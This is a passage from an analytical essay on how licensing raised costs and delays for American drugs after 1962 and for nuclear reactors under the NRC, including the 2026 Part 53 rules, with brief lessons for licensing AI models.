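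Both explanations would apply in Britain too, where thalidomide had been on sale. Britain introduced a safety review in 1963 but did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared how many domestically discovered drugs the American and British industries each launched per million dollars spent on research.

| | 1960–61 | 1966–70 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
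| United States | 0.232 | 0.039 | about sixfold |
| Britain | 0.408 | 0.144 | about threefold |

If American research productivity had fallen only as much as British productivity, it would have been about 0.082 drugs per million dollars in the later period. It was actually 0.039, so each drug cost roughly twice as much as the British trend implied. In their regressions, which used longer series and several different assumptions, the multiple ranged from 1.8 to 2.3.

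The comparison probably understates the American law's effect. British companies also wanted to sell in the United States, so the amendments raised their costs too, and the British safety review may have slowed them a little. But Grabowski and colleagues treated the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation. Later figures support them. Britain began to require proof of efficacy in 1971, and its output per dollar fell by more than half between the late 1960s and the early 1970s, while the American figure fell by about a quarter. The comparison is weakest in its baseline, which includes only two years of British figures from before the American law changed.

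Their result suggests that Peltzman's estimate of the loss is too large. On a proportional scale, the doubling accounts for only about 40% of the sixfold American decline. Applying that share to Peltzman's $300 million to $400 million gives a loss of roughly $120 million to $160 million a year. This estimate is crude, and it doesn't justify the law, because the money saved on useless drugs would shrink in the same proportion. Whether the amendments did more harm than good still depends on how many of the missing drugs were useless.

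After 1962, American doctors had fewer new drugs to prescribe than British doctors. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) found that nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States between 1962 and 1971. People came to call the American delay the "drug lag". It was worst for diseases of the heart and circulation. According to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. Wardell judged that Britain had probably lost little by admitting ineffective drugs, but that its patients had suffered more side effects from new drugs.

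The gap in the number of drugs available later narrowed, but the delay did not. *The drug lag*, a comparison of the years 1977 to 1987, found 70 drugs available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States. Britain still led by an average of 1.9 years, and the lead was no smaller in the second half of the period than in the first. It was 5.1 years for respiratory drugs and 0.8 years for drugs against infection. This difference would make sense if proving efficacy caused the delay, since a trial can show within days or weeks that an antibiotic works but may take years to show that a heart drug prevents deaths.

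American law cannot fully explain why new drugs reached some countries later than others. Most of the studies that *The drug lag issue* (1992) reviewed also found long delays in Sweden and Norway. A launch date also depends on when a company chooses to apply, and companies have commercial reasons to enter some countries first.

### The review of older drugs

The amendments also applied to medicines already on sale, and the review of those medicines produced the best evidence for the amendments. The FDA had to decide whether drugs it had cleared since 1938 for safety alone also worked. In 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine them, and panels of specialists reviewed more than 3,400 products and over 16,000 claims.

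By 1984, the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051, almost a third, not effective, with 167 still pending. The count of ineffective products leaves out some unsupported claims, because a product counted as effective if it worked for just one of the uses on its label. However, "not effective" meant that the maker lacked substantial evidence, so some of those drugs may have helped people. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of drug efficacy study evaluations in labeling and advertising* records that the panels' findings applied to more than 80% of the drugs then on the market.

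A failure rate near one-third is much higher than the 10% of drugs from just before the law that Peltzman placed in his worst group. Much of the difference probably comes from which products were counted. Peltzman's cost estimate covered only new chemical entities. Companies had also been launching nearly 300 other new products a year, about 80% of them combinations of existing ingredients, and the amendments cut that number to fewer than 100. The AMA's reviewers were especially critical of combinations, often because only one ingredient treated the symptom. Peltzman found his data on these products too poor to use and allowed that patients might have gained from losing them. The law may therefore have removed many pointless combinations while also holding back valuable new chemical entities.

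The review also weakens Peltzman's argument that doctors learn from experience. A patient who recovers after taking a pill might have recovered anyway, and a single doctor sees too few cases to tell. A good drug would probably sell steadily over four years, but so would a harmless, useless one that doctors like. Peltzman did have some evidence of learning, since the 16 early drugs that the AMA criticised lost about 13% of their market share each year. However, a thousand products had been on sale without good evidence that they worked.

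Removing old drugs from the market took far longer than keeping them out would have. When the FDA rejects an old drug, the manufacturer can ask for a hearing, and the product may stay on sale while the case is open. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision dated 27 May 2026, on tablets combining oestrogen and androgen, and several cases that remain open 64 years after the law.

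### Faster reviews after 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 sped up review without changing the standard of proof, which makes its effects easier to isolate. Drug companies began paying fees, which the FDA used to hire reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. Typical approval times fell from about two years to about one over the following decade. Critics regard the fees as a route to regulatory capture.

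*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster access was worth between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, compared with an extreme upper limit of 56,000 years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. The two figures are different kinds of number. Philipson and colleagues estimated an economic gain of $14 billion to $31 billion from earlier sales and converted it at $100,000 per year of life, rather than observing patients living longer. If doctors overvalue new drugs, as Kefauver believed, the estimated gain is too high.

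*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined whether the FDA's review deadlines led to harm. Approvals bunched in the last weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the final two months had about five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal as drugs approved at other times, although withdrawals were so few that the plausible range ran from 1.3 to 28 times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers revised their figures but defended the pattern. Difficult applications may also be the ones that take until the deadline, in which case some of those drugs would have caused problems without one. The finding is a reason to let reviewers extend a deadline for a hard case, but it is much weaker evidence against giving the agency more staff.

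By the 2000s the FDA was no longer slow by international standards. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) found that from 2001 to 2010 the FDA's first review of a new drug took a median of 303 days, compared with 366 at the European Medicines Agency. Of 190 drugs that both agencies approved, the FDA approved 64% first. The efficacy requirement was still in force, so it cannot have made the earlier lag unavoidable.

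The FDA has since added several faster routes to approval. Priority review shortens the agency's review deadline for drugs that may offer a significant improvement. Accelerated approval (1992) lets a company rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and confirm the result later. Fast-track status (1997) and breakthrough status (2012) give companies earlier and closer advice from reviewers. In June 2025 the agency announced a national priority voucher, intended to cut reviews for selected companies from the usual ten to twelve months to one or two.

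### Where the delay comes from and who suffers it

The voucher for faster review can save a company about ten months, but trials take years. According to figures assembled by Grabowski and colleagues, a new drug took about 2.5 years from first spending on development to sale in the mid-1950s, and eight years by the early 1970s. The FDA's review grew from 7 months to 27 over the same period, which accounts for 20 of the extra 66 months, or about 30%. The rest came earlier, mostly in testing. The development times are interpolated from one industry scientist's estimates, and companies would have lengthened some tests without the law, but most of the added delay still came before the FDA's review. Accelerated approval can therefore save more time than a faster review because it shortens the trials, but it accepts weaker evidence at the start.

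The harm from delaying a drug is easy to undercount. Doctors could identify the children whom thalidomide injured, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived two years earlier, and their families usually don't know the drug existed. The harm is even harder to detect when companies never develop a drug because the trials would cost too much. Officials can expect a congressional hearing if they approve a dangerous drug but normally hear no complaints if they delay a good one.

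According to Econlib, an online economics library, Wardell estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe alternatives during the five years when nitrazepam, a sleeping drug, was available in Britain but not in the United States. The figure depends on guesses about how many people would have switched to nitrazepam and how many deaths that would have prevented. It could be badly wrong in either direction, but ignoring delay means treating the losses from it as zero, which is certainly wrong.

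AIDS was an exception that supports the explanation, because the people waiting for drugs knew who they were. In 1988 they demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters, and within a few years the agency made experimental drugs easier to get and adopted accelerated approval.

### A safety test without a usefulness test

The 1938 law already imposed a kind of licensing, yet companies introduced new drugs under it at a record rate of more than 50 a year at the end of the 1950s. That number fell steeply after Congress added the proof-of-efficacy requirement and the other 1962 changes. For AI, this suggests separating the question of whether a model is too dangerous to release from the question of whether it is any good. A licence could cover only the danger and leave customers to judge the quality.

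The case for an official test of usefulness is also weaker for AI than for medicines. A doctor can prescribe a useless pill for years without noticing, but a programmer usually finds out quickly whether a model's code runs, and can switch to a rival's model the same day. The loss from a disappointing model falls mainly on the person who chose it. If a model helps someone build a weapon, however, the victims are people who never bought it, and satisfied customers give the developer no reason to prevent the harm. For uses in which customers cannot judge quality, such as medical diagnosis, a regulator could require proof that a model works for those uses without requiring it for the whole model.

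Licensing cannot leave out usefulness entirely, because the acceptable risk depends on the benefit. Even before 1962, the FDA had to consider whether a highly toxic drug worked when deciding if it was safe enough to sell. A legislature could make that judgement once for all AI models by setting a risk limit in the statute. Hinton's test, that a model do more good than harm, would instead require developers to prove usefulness for each one.

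A safety-only licence could still cause long delays if the required tests were slow. Drug companies sell a successful product for a decade or more, so a year's delay is modest by comparison. AI developers often replace their best models within a year, so a review as long as the FDA's could outlast the product. During the review, users would go without the new model's improvements over the one they already have. That loss may be small for most releases and large for a few, and as with drugs, most of the people affected will be unaware of it.

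## How much licensing adds to the cost of nuclear power

Delaying a medicine mostly harms patients, but delaying a reactor also makes its owner pay more interest on a loan that may run to billions of dollars. American reactors became so expensive in the 1970s and 1980s that utilities stopped ordering them. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites a government survey which found that plants begun after 1970 cost on average 241% more than their builders had estimated, before interest. Critics of licensing often blame the regulator for these high costs. Licensing can raise costs through fees, delay, redesign and continuing safety duties, and some of these add far more than others.

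### Fees and application work

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills applicants by the hour. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the rate at $337, or $154 for developers of advanced reactors. The agency calculates the full rate by dividing $789 million of salaries and overheads by the 2.34 million hours that its staff spend directly on safety work. The rate rose from $318 when about 120 of those staff left, because the agency had to divide much the same overheads by fewer hours.

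Since October 2026 the NRC has also capped the total bill for each type of application. The cap is $33.6 million for certifying an entirely new design and $15 million for a combined licence that relies on an already approved design and site. Applicants for advanced reactors pay roughly half as much. The owner of a running reactor pays $5.9 million a year, which is less than a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour for a large plant.

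An applicant usually spends far more on its own work than on paying for the agency's. NuScale, an Oregon company that designs small reactors, said it had spent over $500 million and 2 million labour hours developing the information for its first application (World Nuclear News, *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*). The application was 12,000 pages long, and NuScale made more than 2 million further pages available for inspection. Before applying, it had bought 43,000 hours of NRC staff time for more than $11 million, according to a figure quoted on an industry blog (Atomic Insights, *History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators*).

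The NRC accepted the application in March 2017 and finished its technical review in under 42 months, as scheduled. The certification became final only in January 2023, almost six years after the review began. The Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* credits the approval to more than $400 million of federal spending on small reactors since 2014.

The $500 million is NuScale's own figure, and licensing did not cause all of it. The company would have had to design its reactor and test much of it anyway to convince any sensible customer or insurer.

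Even the full amount is small beside the price of a large plant. Eash-Gates and colleagues give a 2017 estimate of $25 billion for Georgia's Vogtle 3 and 4, which their owners originally expected to cost $14 billion. The final cost was higher than both figures. Today's capped fee for a combined licence like Vogtle's is 0.06% of $25 billion, and NuScale's $500 million would be 2%. A certified design can also be used for any number of plants. Fees and paperwork therefore explain very little of the rise in plant costs, although $500 million is a lot for a company that has not yet sold anything.

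### Delay, redesign and radiation doses

Suppose a utility has borrowed $10 billion to build a reactor and, once it is finished, must wait two years for permission to run it. At 8% interest, the debt grows to $10 billion × 1.08², or $11.66 billion. The wait adds $1.66 billion in interest, about 50 times the NRC's maximum fee for certifying a new design, and the utility has no electricity to sell in the meantime.

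If the same delay comes when the utility has spent only half the money, it adds $0.83 billion in interest. If it comes before construction, when the utility has borrowed little, the added interest is negligible. At 15%, roughly what some utilities paid on new borrowing in 1981, the same delay to a finished plant would cost $3.2 billion, although much of that rate compensated lenders for inflation.

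Eash-Gates and colleagues note that interest made up about 35% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun a decade later. Each dollar spent on construction therefore meant a total cost of about $1.54 for the earlier plants and $2.86 for the later ones. Longer construction and higher interest rates both contributed to the increase, and the NRC had no control over the rates.

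The combined licence was meant to prevent the most expensive delays by settling most disputes before construction. Vogtle's owners received theirs in 2012 and still finished about seven years late, so most of the overrun came after the NRC had given permission to build. The NRC stayed involved during construction, because builders who depart from the approved design may need a licence amendment. It now charges at most $707,000 to review one, but a crew that has to stop work and wait can cost much more.

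A worse problem for many plants begun in the 1970s was that the rules changed during construction. Utilities often started building before their engineers had finished the design, and a new requirement could mean tearing out completed work. In 1988 the Department of Energy's cost database listed many causes of the rising costs, including new safety rules, constant redesign, poor morale among workers and managers preoccupied with inspections.

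Reactor owners also have to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limits. The word "reasonably" lets owners take cost into account, but critics object that the duty has no natural end, because an owner can afford more shielding whenever a plant becomes cheaper to run. For routine releases, however, the NRC's 1975 guidelines valued each person-rem avoided at $1,000, and a designer can stop once further reductions would cost more than that. (A person-rem is a unit of radiation dose added up across everyone exposed.) Where the rules give no such figure, the owner and the inspector have to argue about what is reasonable. The main cost studies do not isolate the effect of this duty, so there is little basis for calling it either the main cause of high costs or a trivial one.

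### What the cost studies found

*A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for U.S. nuclear plants, 1970–2005* (Koomey and Hultman, 2007) examines the busbar costs of individual American reactors. A busbar cost is the full cost, including capital, of each unit of electricity as it leaves the plant. Koomey and Hultman ordered the plants by construction start date and found that costs rose both before and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

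Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) thought that other researchers had generalised too much from the United States and France. They collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all ever built. According to the Breakthrough Institute's summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, costs rose much more slowly in many other countries than in the United States, and fell continuously in South Korea. The three researchers, two of whom worked at this pro-nuclear think tank, concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently tend to become more expensive.

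Lovering and colleagues used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant were built in one night. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that this hides one of the main costs of a slow project. They also thought the French figures were too low. They put the French programme's cost at €83 billion before interest and €106 billion with it, whereas Lovering's source gave €73 billion. They dismissed the falling costs of the 1950s and early 1960s as irrelevant because some of those reactors had less than a tenth of the capacity of a modern one. In the modern era, they wrote, only South Korea's costs appeared to fall, and those figures came from the country's nuclear utility without an independent audit.

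In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied that their critics had confused changes in actual costs with the gap between estimated and final costs. The Breakthrough Institute has since put the data online, which answers a complaint about secrecy but does not mean anyone has audited them.

Overnight costs leave out the interest that builds up when a regulator is slow, which is a serious gap when judging licensing, but they also leave out the effect of changes in interest rates, which regulators don't cause. Much of the dispute is about emphasis. Costs rose in most countries after 1970, as the critics say, and they rose much faster in the United States, as Lovering and colleagues say. All seven countries regulated their reactors, so the need for a licence cannot by itself explain the faster rise in the United States, but American rules, or the way officials applied them,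 could.

Eash-Gates and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of those rules. They first looked at 107 American plants and found that overnight costs rose by a factor of about 2.15 each time total capacity doubled. Industry guidelines assume that costs fall with experience, typically by a few per cent per doubling. Even among plants of the same standard design, later ones cost more, and in three of the four designs the first plant was the cheapest. Safety rules and construction methods were changing over the same years, so this pattern does not show that experience made builders worse.

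They then divided the cost of one standard plant into 61 parts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) quotes the government's cost database, which attributes most of the increase to work to meet "accountability type requirements". This work included regulatory reviews and inspections, but also design review and project control, which a careful builder would need on any complex project.

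Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site, about 30% to research and development, and the remaining 40% to a decline in on-site performance that no rule had directly required.

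The first 30%, often cited as the share caused by safety regulation, is better read as a low estimate, because the research category includes some of the slowdown from the NRC's quality-assurance rules in the 1970s. That category also includes a newer Westinghouse design that cools itself without pumps in an emergency but needs a steel shell five times as thick. Counting the whole category as regulation would raise the share to about 60%, which is probably too high, since Westinghouse also wanted a simpler plant. The researchers assigned the causes using their own judgement. The containment's direct cost was also only 3% to 4% of the plant's total in 1976 and 1987, so the percentage may not hold for a whole plant.

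These estimates all measure the cost of safety rules, which is higher than the cost of licensing alone. If a country enforced the same rules with inspections and fines, without making anyone wait for permission, much of the added cost would remain.

### Three Mile Island and the other explanations

In March 1979, a stuck valve and operator errors led to a partial core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About a third of the American fleet was then under construction, and the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* attributes the surge in those plants' costs to the accident. The timing is consistent with this, since the amount of steel and concrete that nuclear workers installed per hour dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980. In a chart published by the American Enterprise Institute, construction times for the affected plants reach 13 to 17 years and overnight costs reach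 nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

The Three Mile Island accident and regulation are hard to separate as explanations for higher costs, because much of the accident's effect came through new regulation. The NRC demanded more documentation and stricter quality checks from plants that were half-built. Some of those demands addressed real faults that the accident had exposed. Letting the plants open without them would have been cheaper for their owners but might have exposed the public to another accident.

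But it cannot be the whole explanation. Costs were already rising before the accident, and Koomey and colleagues point out that 40% of American reactor cancellations also came before it. Utilities had ordered plants expecting electricity use to keep doubling about every ten years. After the 1973 oil shock, growth fell to less than half its earlier rate. A utility that no longer needed a plant's power had good reason to cancel it or slow the work down, and a slower schedule added interest even if the NRC had caused no delay.

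Coal plants provide a rough comparison because they did not need a reactor licence. Their construction costs rose too. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) lists inflation, interest rates, slower construction and falling productivity among the reasons, along with new pollution controls. At least some of the pressure on nuclear costs therefore came from the wider economy. The wider economy does not explain all of it, since Eash-Gates and colleagues found that productivity fell five to six times faster in nuclear construction than in construction generally.

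Poor management caused part of the difference. Skilled workers on nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because materials and tools had not arrived, work areas were crowded or crews got in each other's way. In a survey at six plants, workers blamed missing materials and tools for 27% of the lost time. At Vogtle and at a similar project in South Carolina, workers placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than expected under industry guidelines. The owners of the South Carolina project abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion, although the NRC had already granted its licences.

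Costs and schedules also varied widely under the same regulator. St. Lucie 2, a Florida reactor under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, took six years and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, less than a third of the highest costs in the AEI chart. This shows that American rules did not force every project to take 15 years, although St. Lucie 2 benefited from an existing reactor on the same site and other utilities might not have been able to match it.

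Weak standardisation made everything else more expensive. Dozens of American utilities ordered reactors, often with their own engineering firms and their own changes to the design. When a rule changed, each utility had to work out its own solution, and the NRC had to review each solution separately. The cost of this repeated work came partly from regulation, but the structure of the industry made it much larger.

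### Low costs in South Korea and France

South Korea has the best cost record in Lovering's data. It started by importing large foreign reactors, so it avoided most of the early experiments that the United States had paid for. A single utility then designed, built and operated all its plants. France also relied on one national utility and a few standard designs, and its costs rose much less steeply than America's. Every reactor in both countries needed government permission, so a country can evidently license reactors and still build them at moderate cost.

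It is harder to say whether strict licensing can go with low costs, because nobody has a good measure of strictness that works across countries. The French state owned the utility during the main building programme, and France had no fully independent nuclear regulator until 2006. In South Korea, investigators found in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts, and the government shut down several reactors. South Korea's costs may have been low partly because the checks were weaker than they looked. Japan's building costs stayed stable from 1980 until 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident, which also suggests that building costs are a poor way to judge a licensing system.

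France's later experience suggests that having one utility is not enough either. Flamanville 3, its first reactor after a long gap in construction, used a new design and went far over budget and schedule. Builders seem to do best when they repeat a familiar design without long breaks and under stable rules. A regulator can help by keeping the rules stable, but it cannot make utilities order reactors steadily.

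### New reactor designs and the comparison with AI

American companies brought few new types of power reactor into commercial use after the 1970s, and licensing probably contributed. A developer that expects to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and several years before its first sale will drop designs with uncertain markets. These abandoned designs are as hard to observe as the medicines that companies never developed. But reactor designers also had few customers, because utilities had mostly stopped ordering plants of any kind.

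NuScale's first planned project shows how hard it is to separate the effect of licensing from other causes. In November 2023 the company and a group of Utah utilities cancelled it because too few buyers had signed up for the power, whose expected price had risen to $89 per megawatt-hour. Earlier that year, a project representative had blamed interest rates and inflation for cost increases across the energy industry (Fortune, 2023). The NRC had not yet approved the larger version of NuScale's reactor that the plant was to use, so regulatory uncertainty may also have put off some buyers. The agency approved that version in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule but too late to revive the project.

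Safety regulation therefore made American reactors substantially more expensive, but the evidence does not show that it was the main reason utilities stopped building them. There is even less evidence that the licence requirement itself, apart from the safety standards behind it, was the reason.

The most expensive parts of nuclear regulation have no close equivalent in AI. Inspectors and builders must start again at each new reactor site, while a developer can run any number of copies of an approved model. Interest also matters much less. At 8% a year, a three-month wait for approval would add about $19 million in interest to a model that cost $1 billion to train.

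Lost sales could cost far more than the interest. If the model would bring in $200 million a month and become obsolete a year from now whenever it is released, a three-month wait would lose $600 million of revenue, about 30 times the interest.

That figure assumes that rivals keep releasing new models during the wait. If every developer faced the same three-month review, each release would come three months later, but each model would still be on sale for about a year before its successor arrived. Developers would then lose much less than $600 million per model. A developer competing with foreign rivals that need no licence would bear most of the loss. The cost therefore depends heavily on how many countries adopt the same rule.

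American utilities had to rebuild parts of half-finished nuclear plants when regulators changed their requirements. The closest parallel in AI would be a regulator changing its tests after a developer had trained its model. The developer might then have to repeat months of work while the model lost value. A legislature could reduce that risk by applying new requirements only to models whose training had not begun, with an exception for serious dangers discovered later.

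## How reactor rules were changed for new designs

The safety rules that made American reactors more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s were written for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away from the core. Every commercial reactor now running in the United States is a light-water reactor. A company with a different design could apply for a licence, but it had to persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one rule at a time, that some of the rules should not apply to it.

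### Rules that assume water

Much of what can go wrong in a reactor depends on its coolant. Light-water power reactors use hot water under high pressure, which flashes into steam if a large pipe breaks, so the plants have thick, airtight containment buildings to hold the steam in. Sodium stays liquid at close to normal air pressure, so a sodium-cooled reactor has less need for a building that can withstand pressure. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. Light-water rules applied literally to a sodium reactor would require more protection against pressure than it needs and omit some of the protection it needs against sodium fires and reactions with water.

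Other rules concern how owners run a plant. One prevents a reactor from automatically adjusting its output to demand on the grid. Another sets a minimum number of licensed operators, a heavy burden for a tiny reactor designed to run almost unattended. A developer that wants to depart from a rule must request an exemption, explain why the rule does not fit and wait for a decision. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has called exemptions "inefficient", "not predictable" and "not clear", according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* in the trade magazine POWER. A company selling another light-water reactor needs few exemptions, so the rules favour the established technology even if nobody intended them to.

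The NRC had known about the problem for decades. It issued a policy statement on advanced reactors in 1986 and first asked for public comment on a rulebook for all reactor technologies in 2006. In 2012, according to NRC's *Part 53*, it told Congress that its safety philosophy suited every kind of reactor but that its detailed requirements "clearly focus on the current fleet". It finished the rulebook in 2026.

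### The three routes to a licence

An applicant can now choose between three sets of rules, which take their names from their place in the federal code.

The Atomic Energy Commission issued Part 50 in 1956. Under it, a company first submits a preliminary design with an analysis of its safety and its effects on the environment. The NRC's staff review the application, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an outside panel, gives its opinion, and the commission holds a hearing before it votes on a construction permit. The company finishes the design while it builds, then submits a final safety analysis and applies for an operating licence. It can start building early, but it may spend billions of dollars without knowing whether it will be allowed to run the plant.

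The NRC introduced Part 52 in 1989 to remove that uncertainty. It can approve a site and certify a design in advance, and a company can then apply for a combined licence to build and operate the plant. The licence lists inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass before the owner loads fuel. But the design has to be nearly complete before construction starts, so Part 52 suits a company selling copies of one design better than a company building its first reactor.

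The commission affirmed Part 53 on 25 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April. An applicant can still choose between a construction permit followed by an operating licence and a combined licence. The main change is what the applicant must prove. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a process that starts from the applicant's own design. The applicant works out which combinations of equipment faults, human errors and outside hazards could cause an accident, and how serious each accident would be. It uses the results to decide which equipment matters for safety and what that equipment must do. It also proposes its own measures of overall risk, which the NRC has to accept.

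The rules still set some fixed limits. In the accidents that a plant's designers must plan for, a person at the edge of the controlled area around the reactor may receive no more than 25 rem of radiation in two hours.

Part 53 drops the single-failure criterion, which requires designers to show that a safety system would still work if any one component failed. Designers usually meet it by installing duplicates, even of parts that rarely fail. The NRC dropped the criterion on the grounds that it ignores how much each part contributes to the overall risk. Designers still may not rely on a single piece of equipment or a single human action to deal with the events that Part 53 covers by risk assessment, but they can now count natural properties of the reactor, such as a chain reaction that slows down as the core heats up.

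The change gives more weight to calculated accident frequencies, even though Fukushima exposed a weakness in them. The old criterion would not have helped at Fukushima either, because the plant already had duplicate generators.

Campbell (2026) notes in *Navigating Nuclear* that the final version of Part 53 also drops the draft's requirement to keep public radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The final version relies instead on the NRC's general radiation rules, and in July 2026 the agency proposed removing the requirement from those too.

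An NRC official expects reviews under Part 53 to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by half, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The NRC, which wrote the rule, estimated in a 2023 draft analysis that it would save the industry and the government between $53.6 million and $68.2 million on a single application.

### What Congress and the president changed

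The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 ordered the NRC to write the rulebook that became Part 53, and gave it until the end of 2027. Some developers considered the early drafts too rigid to use. The NRC revised them and finished more than a year and a half early, partly because the deadline was generous.

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 addressed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fees and purpose. It introduced a discount for developers of advanced reactors, who paid $148 an hour when the discount began in October 2025, while other applicants paid $318. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Finalizes FY 2025 Fee Rule* (2025) calculates that a review costing about $9 million at the full rate would cost just over $4 million at the lower one.

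The act also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement. According to the NRC's *About ADVANCE Act*, the agency now protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use" of nuclear technology. The new wording gives staff a reason to treat a slow approval as a failure, though it does not restore the promotional role that Congress took from the regulator in 1974.

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 required the NRC to decide applications to build and run new reactors within 18 months, and applications to keep existing reactors running within a year. It also required the NRC to completely revise its regulations within 18 months, by November 2026. State of Oklahoma's *Executive Order 14300*, a summary of the order, says the agency also had to cut staff as part of a reorganisation.

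The agency missed that deadline. Nieh said in September that the work would run "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The regulator thus needed more time to rewrite its rules than the order gives it to review a reactor.

### The new rules of 2026

The largest proposal so far, dated 1 July 2026, is 553 pages long and contains 17 measures. One would make it harder for the NRC to order design changes after construction has begun, as it often did in the 1970s. Another would let builders depart from some parts of a certified design without an exemption. The NRC gives the example of Vogtle, where some of the changes that needed its approval "may not have been important to safety".

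A third measure would focus safety analysis on "credible, realistic risks". This could spare designers from preparing for implausible accidents, but someone has to decide which accidents those are, and that judgment can be wrong. The 2011 tsunami was higher than the one the Fukushima plant's owner had planned for.

In July, Nieh expected the commission to consider the final version around the end of the year or in early 2027. In September, the agency proposed a further overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules. It has also proposed a separate Part 57 for very small reactors.

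The NRC has already finished a rule on contested hearings, in which members of the public or other parties challenge an application. The rule, published on 3 November, applies to cases announced from 3 December. Hearings used to wait until the staff had completed their technical review, but they will now begin soon after the NRC accepts an objection for a hearing. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) gives limits of 18, 12 and 6 months, depending on the complexity of the case. The NRC expects most hearings to end sooner, within about 11 to 13.5 months for cases under the two longer limits, according to the National Law Review (2026).

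An earlier hearing could help objectors, because a design is easier to change before the staff approve it. But objectors will have to make at least part of their case without the staff's finished evaluation. After public comments, the NRC dropped two of its proposals. One would have stopped non-lawyers from representing organisations, and the other would have made objectors argue the merits before the agency had accepted their objection for a hearing.

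On 17 November the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a rule that would limit the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the reviews required by law and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The committee would no longer review the NRC's safety research every three years or have the right to a reply within 90 days when it recommends a new rule. The committee's chairman supports the change, which takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports estimated savings of about $390,000 a year, roughly 0.05% of what the NRC spends on salaries and overheads. The savings are too small to justify losing much outside scrutiny, so the argument for the rule depends on whether the committee's reviews were slowing decisions.

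### How long the Kemmerer review took

In March 2024 TerraPower, a reactor developer, applied for permission to build a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The NRC accepted the application for review on 14 May and planned to finish its safety evaluation in August 2026, 27 months later. The staff issued the evaluation on 1 December 2025, and the commission authorised the permit on 4 March 2026. The reactor was the first commercial design without water cooling that the NRC had approved for construction in more than 40 years.

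Accounts of how long this took differ because they start and stop the clock at different points.

| Period measured | Length |
|---|---|
| Formal acceptance to safety evaluation | About 18½ months |
| Formal acceptance to the commission's vote | Almost 22 months |
| Application to vote | About two years |
| Public launch of the design (August 2020) to vote | About five and a half years |

NRC (2026) announced that the staff had finished their technical review of TerraPower's construction permit application in "less than 18 months". The agency chose the most flattering period to report, and even the published dates imply that the review took slightly longer. Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor* (2026) reports that the safety evaluation was finished eight months early. Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026)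 reports that the vote came five months early. It adds that in July 2025 the NRC had shortened its schedule to reach a decision by the end of that year, and missed the new date by about three months.

None of these figures include the operating licence, which TerraPower must apply for separately before it can run the plant. The first three also leave out years of discussions with the NRC before the application. Even so, the review was much faster than NuScale's. The two are not equivalent, because NuScale wanted a complete design certified and TerraPower needed only a construction permit.

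The NRC's fast review of TerraPower's application, completed without major changes to the regulations, is a single case and cannot prove that the ADVANCE Act's new mission was necessary and effective, although Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute argues that it "proves" this. The NRC had accepted the application before Congress passed the act, and TerraPower had made the job easier by keeping its power generation and heat storage separate from the reactor, so that the NRC did not have to license them. During the review, the president ordered the agency to work faster.

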